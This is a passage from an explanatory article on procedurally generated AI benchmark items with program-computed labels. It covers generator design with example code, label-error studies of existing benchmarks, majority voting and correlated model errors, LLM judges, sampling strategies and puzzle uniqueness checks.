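# Procedurally generated benchmark items with executable verifiers

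## What a generated benchmark item is

In artificial intelligence research, a benchmark is a set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare models. Most benchmarks are fixed lists, so every model gets the same questions. A procedurally generated benchmark is a computer program that writes a new question and computes the answer each time it runs. Researchers can generate as many questions as they want without solving any by hand.

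An item is one benchmark question together with its label. The label defines what the benchmark counts as correct, and is usually a single answer but sometimes a test that any correct answer must pass. A grader (a person, a second model or a piece of code) checks a model's response against the label and marks it right or wrong. If the label is wrong, the grader marks correct responses wrong and gives credit to responses that contain the same error as the label.

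Labels usually come from people, who solve the question themselves or take the answer from a contest or a textbook. A cheaper method is to ask several models, or one model several times, and keep the most common answer. The third source is a program that computes the answer from the values in the question. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *VeRA* that the first two methods fail on the hardest questions, where experts are scarce and slow and a majority vote among models is least reliable. Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019) listed "better guarantees on question correctness" among their reasons for generating mathematics questions by program in *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models*. They also conceded that crowd-sourced questions have more varied language and cover more types of problem. Computed labels have roughly this limitation, because they require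 someone to write the answer as a computation, and that isn't possible for many of the questions one might ask a model.

### A generator for the apples problem

Cheng and colleagues introduce their method with a problem small enough to take apart completely. Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob, and the question is how many she has left. An existing question that serves as the model for a generator is a seed problem (unrelated to the random seed that starts a random number generator). Turning this one into a generator begins with deciding what may vary. The two names can change, and so can the fruit and both numbers. Each of these becomes a slot, and the wording that stays fixed around the slots is the template. Three short pieces of code do the rest:

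```
TEMPLATE = ("{giver} has {a} {things} and gives {b} to {taker}. "
            "How many {things} does {giver} have left?")

def sample(rng):                        # sampler
    return dict(giver=rng.choice(NAMES), taker=rng.choice(NAMES),
                things=rng.choice(THINGS),
                a=rng.randint(2, 20), b=rng.randint(1, 20))

def answer(s):                          # answer program
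    if s["giver"] == s["taker"] or s["b"] > s["a"]:
        return False, None
    return True, s["a"] - s["b"]

def check(response, label):             # response checker
    numbers = re.findall(r"\d+", response)
    return bool(numbers) and int(numbers[-1]) == label
```

The sampler picks a value for every slot at random. It draws the number the giver has from 2 to 20 and the number the giver hands over from 1 to 20, so Alice could end up giving away 15 of her 4 apples. The answer program rejects any draw in which the second number exceeds the first, or in which Alice gives apples to Alice. For every other draw, it subtracts the second number from the first. The seed problem refers to Alice as "she", which stops working once Bob can be the giver, so the template repeats the name.

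With ten names and ten kinds of object, this generator can produce 188,100 different valid questions, but they use only 209 different subtractions, with 20 possible answers. A model that always answered "1" would be right about 9% of the time.

The response checker compares the last whole number in the response with the label. If the label is 3, it accepts "Alice has 3 apples left" but rejects "Alice has three apples left", which is a false negative because the response is correct. It can also give a false positive, meaning that it accepts a response that doesn't answer the question. If Alice has 4 apples and gives 2 to Bob, a model that only repeats the question, ending with "gives 2 to Bob", passes because the correct answer is also 2.

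Template, sampler, answer program and response checker together make up the generator. One item drawn from it is an instance.

### The general form

Generators of any size have the same structure, which Cheng and colleagues write in a compact notation. The sampler draws θ (theta), a complete set of slot values, from a probability distribution P. The template turns θ into the text of a question, x = T(θ). The answer program takes the same θ and returns (valid, y) = V(θ), where "valid" is true or false and y is the label. If valid is true, the pair (x, y) becomes an item. If it is false, the generator discards the draw and samples again. For the original problem, θ is (Alice, Bob, apples, 5, 2) and V returns (true, 3), but if the two numbers are swapped, valid is false.

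V takes θ as its input, not x. The label is therefore correct for the slot values, but it is correct for the question only if the template asks for the quantity that V computes. If someone changed the template to ask how many apples Bob received and left the code alone, the arithmetic would still be correct but nearly every label would be wrong. V can't detect ambiguous wording either. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their program certifies a label for a set of values but doesn't ensure that the printed question is clear.

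A benchmark can draw its items at random and still be repeatable, because a computer's random numbers are determined by a starting value. The same starting value gives the same θ and therefore the same item. Cheng and colleagues derive their starting values from fixed identifiers, so another laboratory can reconstruct the exact items behind a published score and can also draw new ones.

### Two programs with one name

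Researchers use the word "verifier" for two different pieces of code. In *VeRA* it means V, the answer program, which validates slot values and computes the label. Grading comes later as a separate step, in which a numerical response must match the label to within 0.001. In Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Gym*, a library of more than 100 generators, a verifier is the code that checks a model's answer. (The word "generator" shifts as well: Cheng and colleagues use it for the sampler alone.)

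Bugs in the two programs affect scores differently. In the apples example, the answer program runs before any model sees the question, so a bug in it spoils the same items for every model. The response checker runs afterwards, on text that each model phrases in its own way, so a bug in it can take many points from one model and none from another, even if both solved exactly the same questions.

For some questions, the two jobs are combined. A maze may have hundreds of correct routes, so no single y can represent them all. The label is then a test, and the response checker needs θ, here the map of the maze, to follow the proposed route and see whether it hits a wall. A proposed solution that code can test directly against the stated conditions, such as a route or a filled-in grid, is called a witness.

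### One check, any number of labels

A person who labels a thousand items must get each one right, but if a program's rule is correct for every valid θ, every label it issues is correct. Cheng and colleagues call this correctness amortization. They give the cost per item as C_synth/N + C_sample, where C_synth is the one-time cost of writing and validating the generator, N is the number of items drawn from it, and C_sample is the cost of drawing one more. As N grows, the first term approaches zero. They report spending about $100 to have a language model write generators for the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a standard collection of school word problems, after which each new item took milliseconds to generate on an ordinary processor.

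If the rule is wrong, it can mislabel many items. Suppose the apples generator mistakenly returns b, the number given away, instead of a − b. Running the program on the seed problem exposes the mistake, because it returns 2 and the known answer is 3. But if the seed problem had started with 4 apples, the faulty program would have returned the right answer, 2, and passed. It would then have mislabeled 199 of the 209 possible subtractions. Cheng and colleagues identify this as the main risk when a language model writes a generator without a known answer to test it against: the code may omit a condition, solve for the wrong quantity or contain an algebra mistake, and the error then spreads unnoticed to many items.

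Errors of this kind are concentrated in the items from a faulty generator, whereas human slips tend to be scattered across a benchmark. If a benchmark draws equally on 100 generators and one of them has the bug just described, about 1% of the labels are wrong whether the researcher draws a thousand items or a million. A larger sample reduces the random error in a model's score but not the error caused by these labels. However, correcting one line and running the program again fixes all of them at once.

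### From school tests to language models

The method comes from educational testing, where it is called automatic item generation. An early landmark is Hively, Patterson and Page's *A "Universe-Defined" System of Arithmetic Achievement Tests* (1968), which defined a subject by rules that could generate every question in it. Testing specialists later called the template with its slots by many names, including item form, shell, schema and frame, before mostly settling on "item model". *The interactive reading task* gives what is probably the smallest example, X + Y = ?, where X and Y are whole numbers from 0 to 9.

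Cost and security sustained interest in generating test questions automatically. A computer-based exam given year-round continually exposes its questions, so they have to keep being replaced. Gierl and Lai (2013), in *Using Automated Processes to Generate Test Items*, cite one estimate that writing a question by hand costs $1,500 to $2,500, and another that a 40-question adaptive test given twice a year needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions. At those rates, a 2,000-question bank would cost $3 million to $5 million.

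An example from the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), the American graduate admissions test, already has nearly all the parts of a modern generator. In *A Feasibility Study of On-the-Fly Item Generation in Adaptive Testing*, Bejar, Lawless and colleagues (2003) converted 147 questions from a pool of 408 into item models. In one model, a map has a scale of 1 centimeter to 30 kilometers, and the test-taker must say which is greater, the distance on the map between two cities 2,000 kilometers apart or 60 centimeters. The scale can be 30, 60 or 90 kilometers to the centimeter, and the distance between the cities can be 2,000 or 4,000 kilometers. The second quantity is that distance divided by the scale and rounded down to a multiple of ten, so the first quantity is always greater and the answer key is always "A". The item's writer chose the answer first and built the question around it, a technique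 now called a planted answer.

That key is correct only because of the permitted values. If the scale could be any multiple of ten, it could be 40, and 2,000 kilometers would then measure exactly 50 centimeters. The formula would also give 50, so the two quantities would be equal and the key would be wrong. A label's correctness can therefore depend on the sampler's ranges, and someone who later widens them for more variety may make the label wrong without changing it.

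In the GRE experiment, test-takers' scores on the generated adaptive test agreed with their ordinary GRE scores about as closely as scores from two sittings of the GRE agree with each other. However, Sommer and Arendasy (2025), in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, warn that once an item model, or template, leaks, every question made from it is compromised. They also describe generators with a second component that checks whether the scoring key is factually correct, so testing specialists evidently did not assume that computed keys were always right.

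Machine learning researchers wrote similar programs for other purposes. The bAbI tasks, introduced in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015), are 20 types of simple question about a simulated world that works like a text adventure game. Characters walk between rooms and pick things up, and a small grammar turns the log of their actions into sentences. If Joe goes to the playground and then gets the football, the program can answer "Where is the football?" by looking up the football's location in the simulation, so nobody has to interpret the story. Weston and colleagues restricted answers to a word or a list of words so that grading would be clear-cut, and they described the tasks as noiseless. The tasks were also limited by their simplicity, with a total vocabulary of about 150 words.

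Four years later, Saxton and colleagues, then at DeepMind, used the method to build a dataset of school mathematics up to age 16, with 2 million training questions for each type of problem. Purely random sampling worked badly because a random pair of linear equations rarely has whole-number solutions and a random arithmetic expression often equals zero. For most problem types, they therefore sampled the answer first and worked backwards to a question. Their grader gave credit only when a response matched the label character for character.

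Many of the larger collections since then exist mainly to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts questions, a program checks each final answer, and the answers that pass earn a reward that makes similar responses more likely. The reward depends only on the final answer, so the model can use any line of reasoning. Stojanovski and colleagues built *Reasoning Gym* for this purpose, arguing that questions written by people or collected from the internet would run short, while a generator with adjustable difficulty would not. *VeRA* (February 2026) starts from existing benchmarks and addresses the same worry the examination boards had. Benchmarks such as GSM8K have circulated for so long that a model may remember the answers, but a generator written from each old problem can replace it with one the model has not seen.

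## Label errors from human annotators and model voting

The people who write and label benchmark items make mistakes, and some of their questions are unclear. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology rechecked items from fifteen well-known benchmarks to find out how often this happens. They chose benchmarks on which leading models already scored close to the maximum. They wanted to turn each into a "platinum benchmark", a version on which a perfect model would score 100%.

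### Fifteen benchmarks checked by hand

The team gave several leading models between 109 and 600 items from each benchmark, then read every item where at least one model's answer differed from the label. Except in one set of questions about photographs, they accepted an item unread if every model matched its label. Their counts of label errors are therefore minimums, because they would have missed any labeling mistake that every model also made.

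They sorted the faults into four types. Some items are mislabeled. In one problem from SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, the text includes "You had 14 bags" and the question is how many bags there are, but the label is 2. Other questions contradict themselves, such as a GSM8K problem that begins with ten cattle stalls and later has twenty. Others are ambiguous, such as a GSM8K problem about how many fish two people caught, where the catch includes starfish. Finally, some questions lack necessary information, such as one about a curve that omits the curve's equations. The team corrected the label if that was the only fault and removed the item if the question itself was bad.

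The table below gives the counts Vendrow and colleagues report for fourteen of the benchmarks, and the percentages of faulty items calculated from those counts. The last column gives the share of the models' recorded failures that came from faults in the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Subject | Items checked | Bad questions | Wrong labels | Faulty items | Failures due to faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
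| SingleOp | Mathematics | 159 | 9 | 0 | 5.7% | 90% |
| SingleEq | Mathematics | 109 | 9 | 0 | 8.3% | 93% |
| MultiArith | Mathematics | 174 | 3 | 3 | 3.4% | 89% |
| SVAMP | Mathematics | 300 | 27 | 3 | 10.0% | 77% |
| GSM8K | Mathematics | 300 | 26 | 1 | 9.0% | 48% |
| MMLU High School Math | Mathematics | 270 | 2 | 0 | 0.7% | 5% |
| Logical Deduction | Logic | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Object Counting | Logic | 200 | 9 | 0 | 4.5% | 24% |
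| Navigate | Logic | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| TabFact | Tables | 200 | 27 | 3 | 15.0% | 75% |
| HotpotQA | Reading | 250 | 66 | 6 | 28.8% | 91% |
| SQuAD2.0 | Reading | 250 | 86 | 4 | 36.0% | 82% |
| DROP | Reading | 250 | 41 | 6 | 18.8% | 77% |
| Winograd WSC | Common sense | 200 | 5 | 0 | 2.5% | 10% |

The fifteenth benchmark, VQA v2.0, consists of questions about photographs. The team discarded 352 of its 600 items, but this overstates the number of bad questions because the items came in pairs and the team dropped both if either was ambiguous.

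Two figures in the paper's text are lower than its counts. The text gives an error rate of 5% for GSM8K without a derivation, but the counts show errors in 27 of 300 items, or 9%. The text also mentions problems in "up to 30%" of reading comprehension items, but the figure for SQuAD2.0 is 36%. The counts are better to use because they show how many items each percentage is based on.

*KisMATH* (2025) found far fewer faults in GSM8K. It compared the labels of 1,000 test items with the answers of one model, OpenAI's o3, and found 11 wrong labels and 9 ambiguous questions, or 2% in all. Both checks found few plainly wrong labels (1 in 300 and 11 in 1,000), so the gap comes almost entirely from bad questions (8.7% against 0.9%). A search with one strong model flags fewer items than a search with several, and reviewers differ on how unclear a question must be before they reject it.

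The three logic sets come from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks from many contributors, and Vendrow and colleagues attribute the sets' low error rates to their being generated by a program. Logical Deduction involves working out the order of three objects, Object Counting involves counting the things in a list, and Navigate involves deciding whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. None of the 600 items had a wrong label, and the only faulty items were nine bad questions in Object Counting. The paper doesn't explain what was wrong with them, but this pattern is what one would expect when a program computes the answers, because it can't detect bad wording.

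This is weaker evidence for generated labels than it looks. One generator bug can affect many items, so 600 items from three generators are closer to three independent checks than to 600. Error rates also depend heavily on the subject. People wrote the high school mathematics questions, and only 2 of those 270 were faulty, a lower rate than in Object Counting. Reading comprehension questions often have several acceptable answers, and no simple script could have produced most of these questions. SQuAD2.0 has the further problem that its question writers deliberately made some questions unanswerable, such as "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?"

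Expert review also misses errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 1,042 legal questions in which reviewers edited 93% of the items. One answer option still read "thirty percent (10%)", and two of the ten hardest multiple-choice questions depended on a government resolution that the models never saw. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI corrected 135 problems in its benchmark of very difficult, expert-written mathematics and removed several more. Rechecking can also introduce errors. Vendrow and colleagues compared 100 of their items with an earlier expert revision of the same questions and disagreed on one, where the expert had replaced a correct label with a wrong one.

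### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 5% of its labels are wrong, and a model answers 99% of questions correctly. On the 950 items with correct labels, the model makes 9.5 mistakes on average. Each of the other 50 items counts as a failure unless the model gives the same wrong answer as the label. If it never does, the benchmark records about 59.5 failures, 50 of them (84%) on mislabeled items.

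The model scores about 94%, and a perfect model would score only 95%. A model that makes twice as many real mistakes would score about 93%. Anyone comparing the first model with this one would see 59.5 failures against 69 and might conclude that they are about equally reliable.

The example assumes that the model fails every faulty item, which is too pessimistic for GSM8K. The average model in the MIT study failed 10.1 of the 300 original items and 5.2 items after the cleanup, so the 27 faulty items accounted for only about 5 failures. Models can still give the expected answer to a faulty question because an ambiguous question often has one reading that most people would choose. They may also have seen some of the answers in training. Even so, faulty items caused about half of the recorded failures on GSM8K and about nine in ten on HotpotQA.

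When most of the remaining failures look like label errors, researchers tend to retire the benchmark and may overlook real mistakes by the models. In one problem from the MIT study, 67 classrooms of 66 students need buses with 6 seats, so the answer is exactly 737 buses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet computed 737 but rounded up to 738, explaining that there can't be a fraction of a bus. It made the same kind of mistake on a problem about dog food.

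The team wrote a small generator to test whether this was a coincidence. It chose the number of buses and the seats per bus, multiplied them to get the number of passengers, and asked how many buses the group needed. The label was certain because the generator had chosen the number of buses itself. When that number was prime, the model wrongly rounded up 20% of the time.

### The arithmetic of voting

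The mathematical case for labeling questions by majority vote dates to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority vote becomes more accurate as voters are added, provided that each voter is better than chance and votes independently.

Take a question with two possible answers and five independent voters, each of whom is right with probability p. The majority is right if three, four or five voters are right, which has the probability

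10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

If five independent voters are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time, which is worse than a single voter. With nine voters, the figures become about 90% and 27%. Adding voters therefore helps on questions that most models can answer and hurts on questions with a tempting wrong answer. This supports the warning in *VeRA* about voting on the hardest questions.

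Independence matters just as much. If five voters who are each right 70% of the time always give the same answer, the majority is also right only 70% of the time. If they copy one another on half of the questions and vote independently on the rest, the majority is right 77% of the time. Copying also makes agreement less informative. A unanimous answer is right 98.6% of the time when the five voters are independent, but only 70% of the time when they are copies of one voter.

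### How often models share mistakes

Different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

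Wrong labels may explain some of this agreement. If a label is wrong, two models that both answer correctly appear to share a mistake, and such cases make up more of the apparent errors as models improve. But label errors can't plausibly explain all of the agreement. One model from Google and one from the company Writer both missed about 22% of the questions and chose the same wrong option on nearly all of those.

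Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a vote loses in this way. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The labels came from the majority of 100 people per item. Kohli converts the nine votes into an equivalent number of independent ones with the formula

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of voters and φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. If φ is 0, all nine votes count in full, and if it is 1, they amount to a single vote. Kohli measured 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. At that level of correlation, no number of additional models could bring the total above 2.6.

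A majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. In a simulation, nine independent voters with the same individual error patterns reached about 94%. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy closed little of that gap. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas unanimous independent voters would almost never be wrong. On two related datasets, the best single model beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

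Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. If all nine models favor a reasonable minority reading of an item, the calculation counts nine shared errors, so the result may not apply to questions with one definite answer.

The Colombian law questions have a single correct option, and voting did no better on them. On questions that models missed, the failing models picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the items, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues also found that at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the items, but nobody can tell which one without knowing the answer.

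### When models outvote a label

Models can also vote on questions that already have labels. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks with a total of 48,662 questions. They flagged a question if at least half of the models with a readable answer agreed on an answer that differed from the label. GPT-5.4 then checked 998 of the 1,140 flagged questions against sources such as official vulnerability databases and technical standards.

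The label was right in 653 of the checked cases (65.4%) and wrong in 238 (23.8%). In another 16 cases (1.6%), both the label and the models' majority answer were wrong, and in 91 (9.1%) the evidence was inconclusive. Replacing the labels with the majority answer would have made nearly three correct labels wrong for every one it corrected.

These percentages apply only to questions on which models had already disagreed with the label, so they aren't error rates for the benchmarks. The check found wrong labels on 254 items, about 0.5% of all the questions. The true figure may be higher, because the team did not check items on which most models agreed with the label. The checker, GPT-5.4, was also one of the ten voters and might have favored its own answers. Two people rechecked 50 of its decisions. They confirmed 46, found two mistakes and could not settle the other two.

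A correct answer program would have avoided some of the errors. In one question, the label for the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data is 60 bytes, but 20 + 32 is 52. Other cases involve no computation. For one software flaw, the label matches the severity rating in the US National Vulnerability Database, but the US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the flaw differently. GPT-5.4 chose CISA's rating after reading the flaw's description, which is a judgment about evidence that subtraction or a search algorithm can't make.

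The same vote is much more useful for finding possible label errors than for confirming them. The flagged items made up about 2% of the questions, and roughly one in four of those checked had a wrong label, so a reviewer can find many errors without reading the whole benchmark. The MIT team used a more sensitive version of this method, reading every item that any model missed. Stanford AI Lab's *fantastic bugs* describes a statistical alternative, related to the item response theory used in educational testing, that flags questions on which better models don't do better. A language model then does an initial review of the flagged items.

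### Models as graders

Some benchmarks also use a large language model (LLM), called an LLM judge, to grade responses. Grading is fairly easy if the judge has a short, correct label and only needs to find the matching answer in a response. Berriche and colleagues checked 80 randomly chosen decisions by their judge and found no mistakes. On 120 deliberately difficult cases, it was right 113 times. Its mistakes included giving credit for an answer that the tested model had mentioned but never settled on.

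Judges make more serious errors when they share a weakness with the model they grade. Kim and colleagues tested replacing the labels with a judge's own answers. The judge then accepts a wrong answer whenever it made the same mistake, which inflates the scores of weaker models, especially those from the company that made the judge. It also marks a stronger model wrong for correctly answering a question that the judge got wrong.

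Small models used as judges tend to be too lenient. In *SLMJury* (2026), false positives made up about 60–65% of the three best judges' errors. The judges also rejected some correct mathematical solutions because of unusual notation.

LLM judges on a panel tend to make the same errors, as do models that vote on labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 92 errors that one judge made on HealthBench, a medical benchmark that grades responses against written criteria. Three LLM judges repeated the wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent.

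For many tasks, however, the realistic alternative to an LLM judge is a person, and people disagree too. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), two groups of people decided whether long research reports and records of programming work met specific criteria. The groups agreed on 90.4% of the decisions and resolved the rest by going back to the evidence. Against the final labels, the best LLM judge scored 94.7 out of 100 on the research reports, and the human reference score was 94.5. On programming, the figures were 89.4 and 90.5. Majority voting improved the judges' accuracy, although each additional vote helped less.

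A judge can also rank models well without being right about every response. Manrique and colleagues used two LLM judges to compare free-text legal answers from fifteen models with answers written by experts. Legal experts graded a sample without knowing which model had written each answer, and their ranking of the models closely matched the judges' ranking, with a rank correlation above 0.88.

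## Templates and samplers

Some combinations of slot values describe an impossible situation, and others produce a puzzle with two correct answers. Even with good values, the template may produce an unclear question. Whoever writes the generator has to rule out all three problems for the computed label to be meaningful.

### Slots and constraints

Every slot has a type and a set of permitted values. Cheng and colleagues allow integers, fractions and choices from a list. They also set limits on single slots and constraints that link several slots. In one of their examples, the answer is the total number of items in *a* rows of *b* items each, plus *c* extra items. The sampler draws *a* and *b* from 2 to 20 and *c* from 1 to 10, and *a* and *b* must differ.

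Some constraints are common sense, such as the rule that Alice can't give away more apples than she has, but others take some mathematics to spot. A 2024 problem from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high school contest, gives a triangle's R, the radius of the circle through its corners, and r, the radius of the circle that touches its sides. The problem specifies a right angle between two lines and asks for the product of two sides. Cheng and colleagues' answer program uses a formula that simplifies to 6Rr, which gives 468 for the original values, R = 13 and r = 6.

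The same formula gives 144 for R = 6 and r = 4, but no such triangle exists, because R is at least 2r in every triangle. Evaluating the formula doesn't reveal the problem, so the generator needs an explicit constraint that R ≥ 2r.

### Rejection and constructive sampling

The apples generator satisfies its constraints by rejection sampling. It draws every value freely and starts again if the result is invalid. Of the 380 possible pairs of numbers, 209 are valid, and two names drawn from a list of ten differ 90% of the time. The answer program therefore accepts about half of the draws, and each item takes two draws on average.

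The cost rises quickly as constraints are added. Suppose there are k independent constraints and a random draw satisfies each with probability p. The draw satisfies all of them with probability q = pᵏ. The first success comes on draw n with probability (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹q, and the average value of n is 1/q. The expected number of draws is therefore

1/pᵏ.

A sampler that discards invalid puzzles can need a large number of draws to get a valid one. In Futoshiki, for example, every row and column of a grid contains each number once, and "less than" or "greater than" signs stand between some neighboring cells. If a sampler fills in a grid and then draws each sign at random, each sign has a 50% chance of agreeing with the grid. A puzzle with 4 signs takes 16 draws on average, one with 12 signs takes 4,096, and one with 20 signs takes more than a million. In most generators the constraints aren't independent,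 so developers have to measure the acceptance rate.

Constructive sampling, which Cheng and colleagues call coherent sampling, generates values that satisfy the constraints from the start. A constructive Futoshiki sampler fills in the grid and then chooses each inequality sign to match the two numbers beside it, so it never has to reject a sign.

*REASONING CORE* (Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler, 2026) describes a library of 50 generators, one of which constructs systems of equations. It starts with a whole-number solution, such as x = 3 and y = 2, and combines these two equations to make new ones. Adding twice the second to the first gives x + 2y = 7, and adding three times the result to the second gives 3x + 7y = 23. Both steps are reversible, so the new equations have the same single solution as the original ones.

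Constructive sampling can change how often each item appears. Suppose the apples sampler drew Alice's apples from 2 to 20 and then drew the number she gives away from 1 up to that total. It would never draw an invalid pair. But a total of 2 allows two possible gifts and a total of 20 allows twenty, so "2 apples, gives away 1" would come up ten times as often as "20 apples, gives away 1". The answer would be 1 in 13.7% of items, compared with 9.1% if all valid pairs were equally likely. Choosing each total with probability proportional to its size would make the pairs equally likely.

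The rows-and-items example has a similar side effect. If *a* and *b* come out equal, the sampler adds 1 to *b*. This avoids a second draw, but it roughly doubles the share of items in which *b* is one more than *a*. If both numbers are 20, *b* becomes 21, which is outside its original range.

Many constraints have no known convenient construction. Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2026) report in *Reasoning Core*, an earlier paper on the same library, that many of its tasks use rejection sampling together with external solvers, whose running times vary widely. They stop any solver that exceeds a time limit, which they raise for harder settings, and cap how often each answer can appear in a batch. Generating 10 million examples took about three days on 48 processor threads.

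A time limit filters out the items that take the solver longest, which may be among the hardest. Cheng and colleagues allow 300 seconds per run and discard any generator that can't produce one valid item in that time.

### Reproducing an item

Rejection sampling complicates reproducibility. If a generator draws all its items from one stream of random numbers, a single extra rejection changes every later item. Cheng and colleagues avoid this by computing a separate starting value for each item from three identifiers: the seed problem, the generator and the item's position in the sequence. They pass these through a cryptographic hash, a function that turns text into a random-looking number but always gives the same number for the same text. In Python, this could look as follows:

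```
key = f"{problem_id}/{generator_id}/{index}"
digest = hashlib.sha256(key.encode()).digest()
rng = random.Random(int.from_bytes(digest[:8], "big"))
```

Item 500 is then the same whether or not anyone has generated the first 499. Python's built-in hash function would not work here, because by default it gives a different number for the same text each time Python starts.

The identifiers are enough to regenerate an item only while the code stays the same. Widening a range or updating a solver can change the item, and so can a slower computer that reaches the time limit. Sileo and colleagues therefore fix the software versions, store the accepted items and record the exact items used in each experiment. For private tests, Cheng and colleagues recommend keeping the identifiers and random keys secret, since anyone with them and the code could generate the questions in advance.

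### Solvability and uniqueness

Many puzzles need a further filter, because values that look valid individually can still produce a puzzle with no solution or several. Knights-and-knaves puzzles are one example. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which from what they say.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, built a generator for these puzzles. Let Bᵢ be true if person i is a knight, and let Sᵢ be true if that person's statement is true. A solution is any assignment of knights and knaves that satisfies

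(B₁ ⇔ S₁) ∧ (B₂ ⇔ S₂) ∧ … ∧ (B_N ⇔ S_N).

Each person is a knight if and only if what they say is true. With two people, there are only four possible assignments, so a program can test them all. The table shows which assignments fit each of three puzzles.

| A | B | A says "We are both knaves" | A and B each call the other a knight | A calls B a knight, B calls A a knave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Knight | No | Yes | No |
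| Knight | Knave | No | No | No |
| Knave | Knight | Yes | No | No |
| Knave | Knave | No | Yes | No |
| **Solutions** | | **1** | **2** | **0** |

The generator accepts the puzzle in which A says of A and B, "We are both knaves." *Knights, Knaves, and Logical Reasoning* (Papacchini, 2016) sets this classic exercise for students to solve with the same four-row table. A knight can't truthfully claim to be a knave, so A is a knave. A's statement is therefore false, which means B must be a knight.

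If A and B each call the other a knight, they could both be knights telling the truth or both be knaves lying. The generator rejects this puzzle because, if it stored "both knights" as the label, it would mark "both knaves" wrong even though that answer also fits the statements. The benchmark of 2,400 such puzzles in *Liar, Liar, Logical Mire* (2024) also includes only those with exactly one solution.

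A filter is useful only if the sampler sometimes produces a puzzle that passes. If every statement in a puzzle simply calls one person a knight or a knave, swapping knights and knaves throughout any solution gives another solution. The swap reverses the truth of every statement, but it also reverses whether each speaker is honest. Solutions therefore come in pairs, so no puzzle of this kind has exactly one, however many people it involves, and a sampler limited to these statements would run forever without producing a puzzle that passes.

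Xie and colleagues combine simple claims with "and", "or", "not", "if" and "if and only if", which makes unique solutions possible. They found that about 30% of 100,000 random eight-person puzzles had a unique solution, so the generator draws about 3.3 puzzles for each one it keeps. They estimate that about 10²⁴ different eight-person puzzles exist. Because there are so few two-person puzzles, they used only 200 for training, compared with 1,000 for each larger size.

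Other tasks need different tests of uniqueness. One of Sileo and colleagues' generators removes a line from a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and offers several replacements. It tries each replacement and keeps the item only if exactly one completes the proof. Another generator keeps a game position only if there is a single best move.

A generator can also repair an ambiguous item by adding information. In one task, the model receives example inputs and outputs and has to write a short program that turns each input into its output. The generator picks examples that rule out every program simpler than the intended one.

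An unsolvable item can be fair if the instructions allow for it. The shortest-path task in Reasoning Gym, the library by Stojanovski and colleagues, blocks grid cells at random, and its instructions are to answer "infeasible" if no route exists. Reasoning Core's equation task has labels for systems with no solution and for systems with many.

### Reasoning Gym's principles and parameters

Stojanovski and colleagues list three design principles for Reasoning Gym:

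- **Algorithmic verifiability:** code can check every answer without human judgment.
- **Large solution spaces:** there are many possible answers, so a model gains more from a general method than from memorizing answers or exploiting the scoring.
- **Parametric difficulty control:** adjustable settings make the items easier or harder.

The size of a task's solution space depends on its settings. A two-person knights-and-knaves puzzle, the library's default, has four possible answers, so a random guess is right a quarter of the time. An eight-person puzzle has 256 possible answers.

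The library's settings fall into three groups. Difficulty parameters control the amount of work, such as the number of points in a graph or the length of a word. Structural parameters change basic properties of the problem, such as the number of dimensions or the depth of a proof. Stylistic parameters change names, number formats and the story around a problem, and are meant to keep the difficulty the same.

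One sample item replaces knights and knaves with sages and fools. Zoey says that Riley is a fool, and Riley says, "Zoey is a sage or Riley is a sage." The answer is that Zoey is a fool and Riley is a sage. The number of people and the complexity of their statements control the difficulty, while the names and the words "sage" and "fool" are stylistic.

These groups reflect what the designers intended, and models may respond differently. In the task of counting the 1s in a binary number, the numbers range from 1 to 2,147,483,647 in the easy setting and from 1,000,000 to 100,000,000 in the hard setting. About 95% of the numbers in the easy range are larger than any in the hard range. Changes in style can also affect accuracy. Xie and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary knights-and-knaves puzzles got almost none right when the puzzle defined knights as the liars, although the logic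 was the same.

### New rules in Reasoning Core

Most generators change the details of a problem but keep its rules. For example, Reasoning Gym has tasks for Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a warehouse, and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Each new item has a different starting position but the same legal moves.

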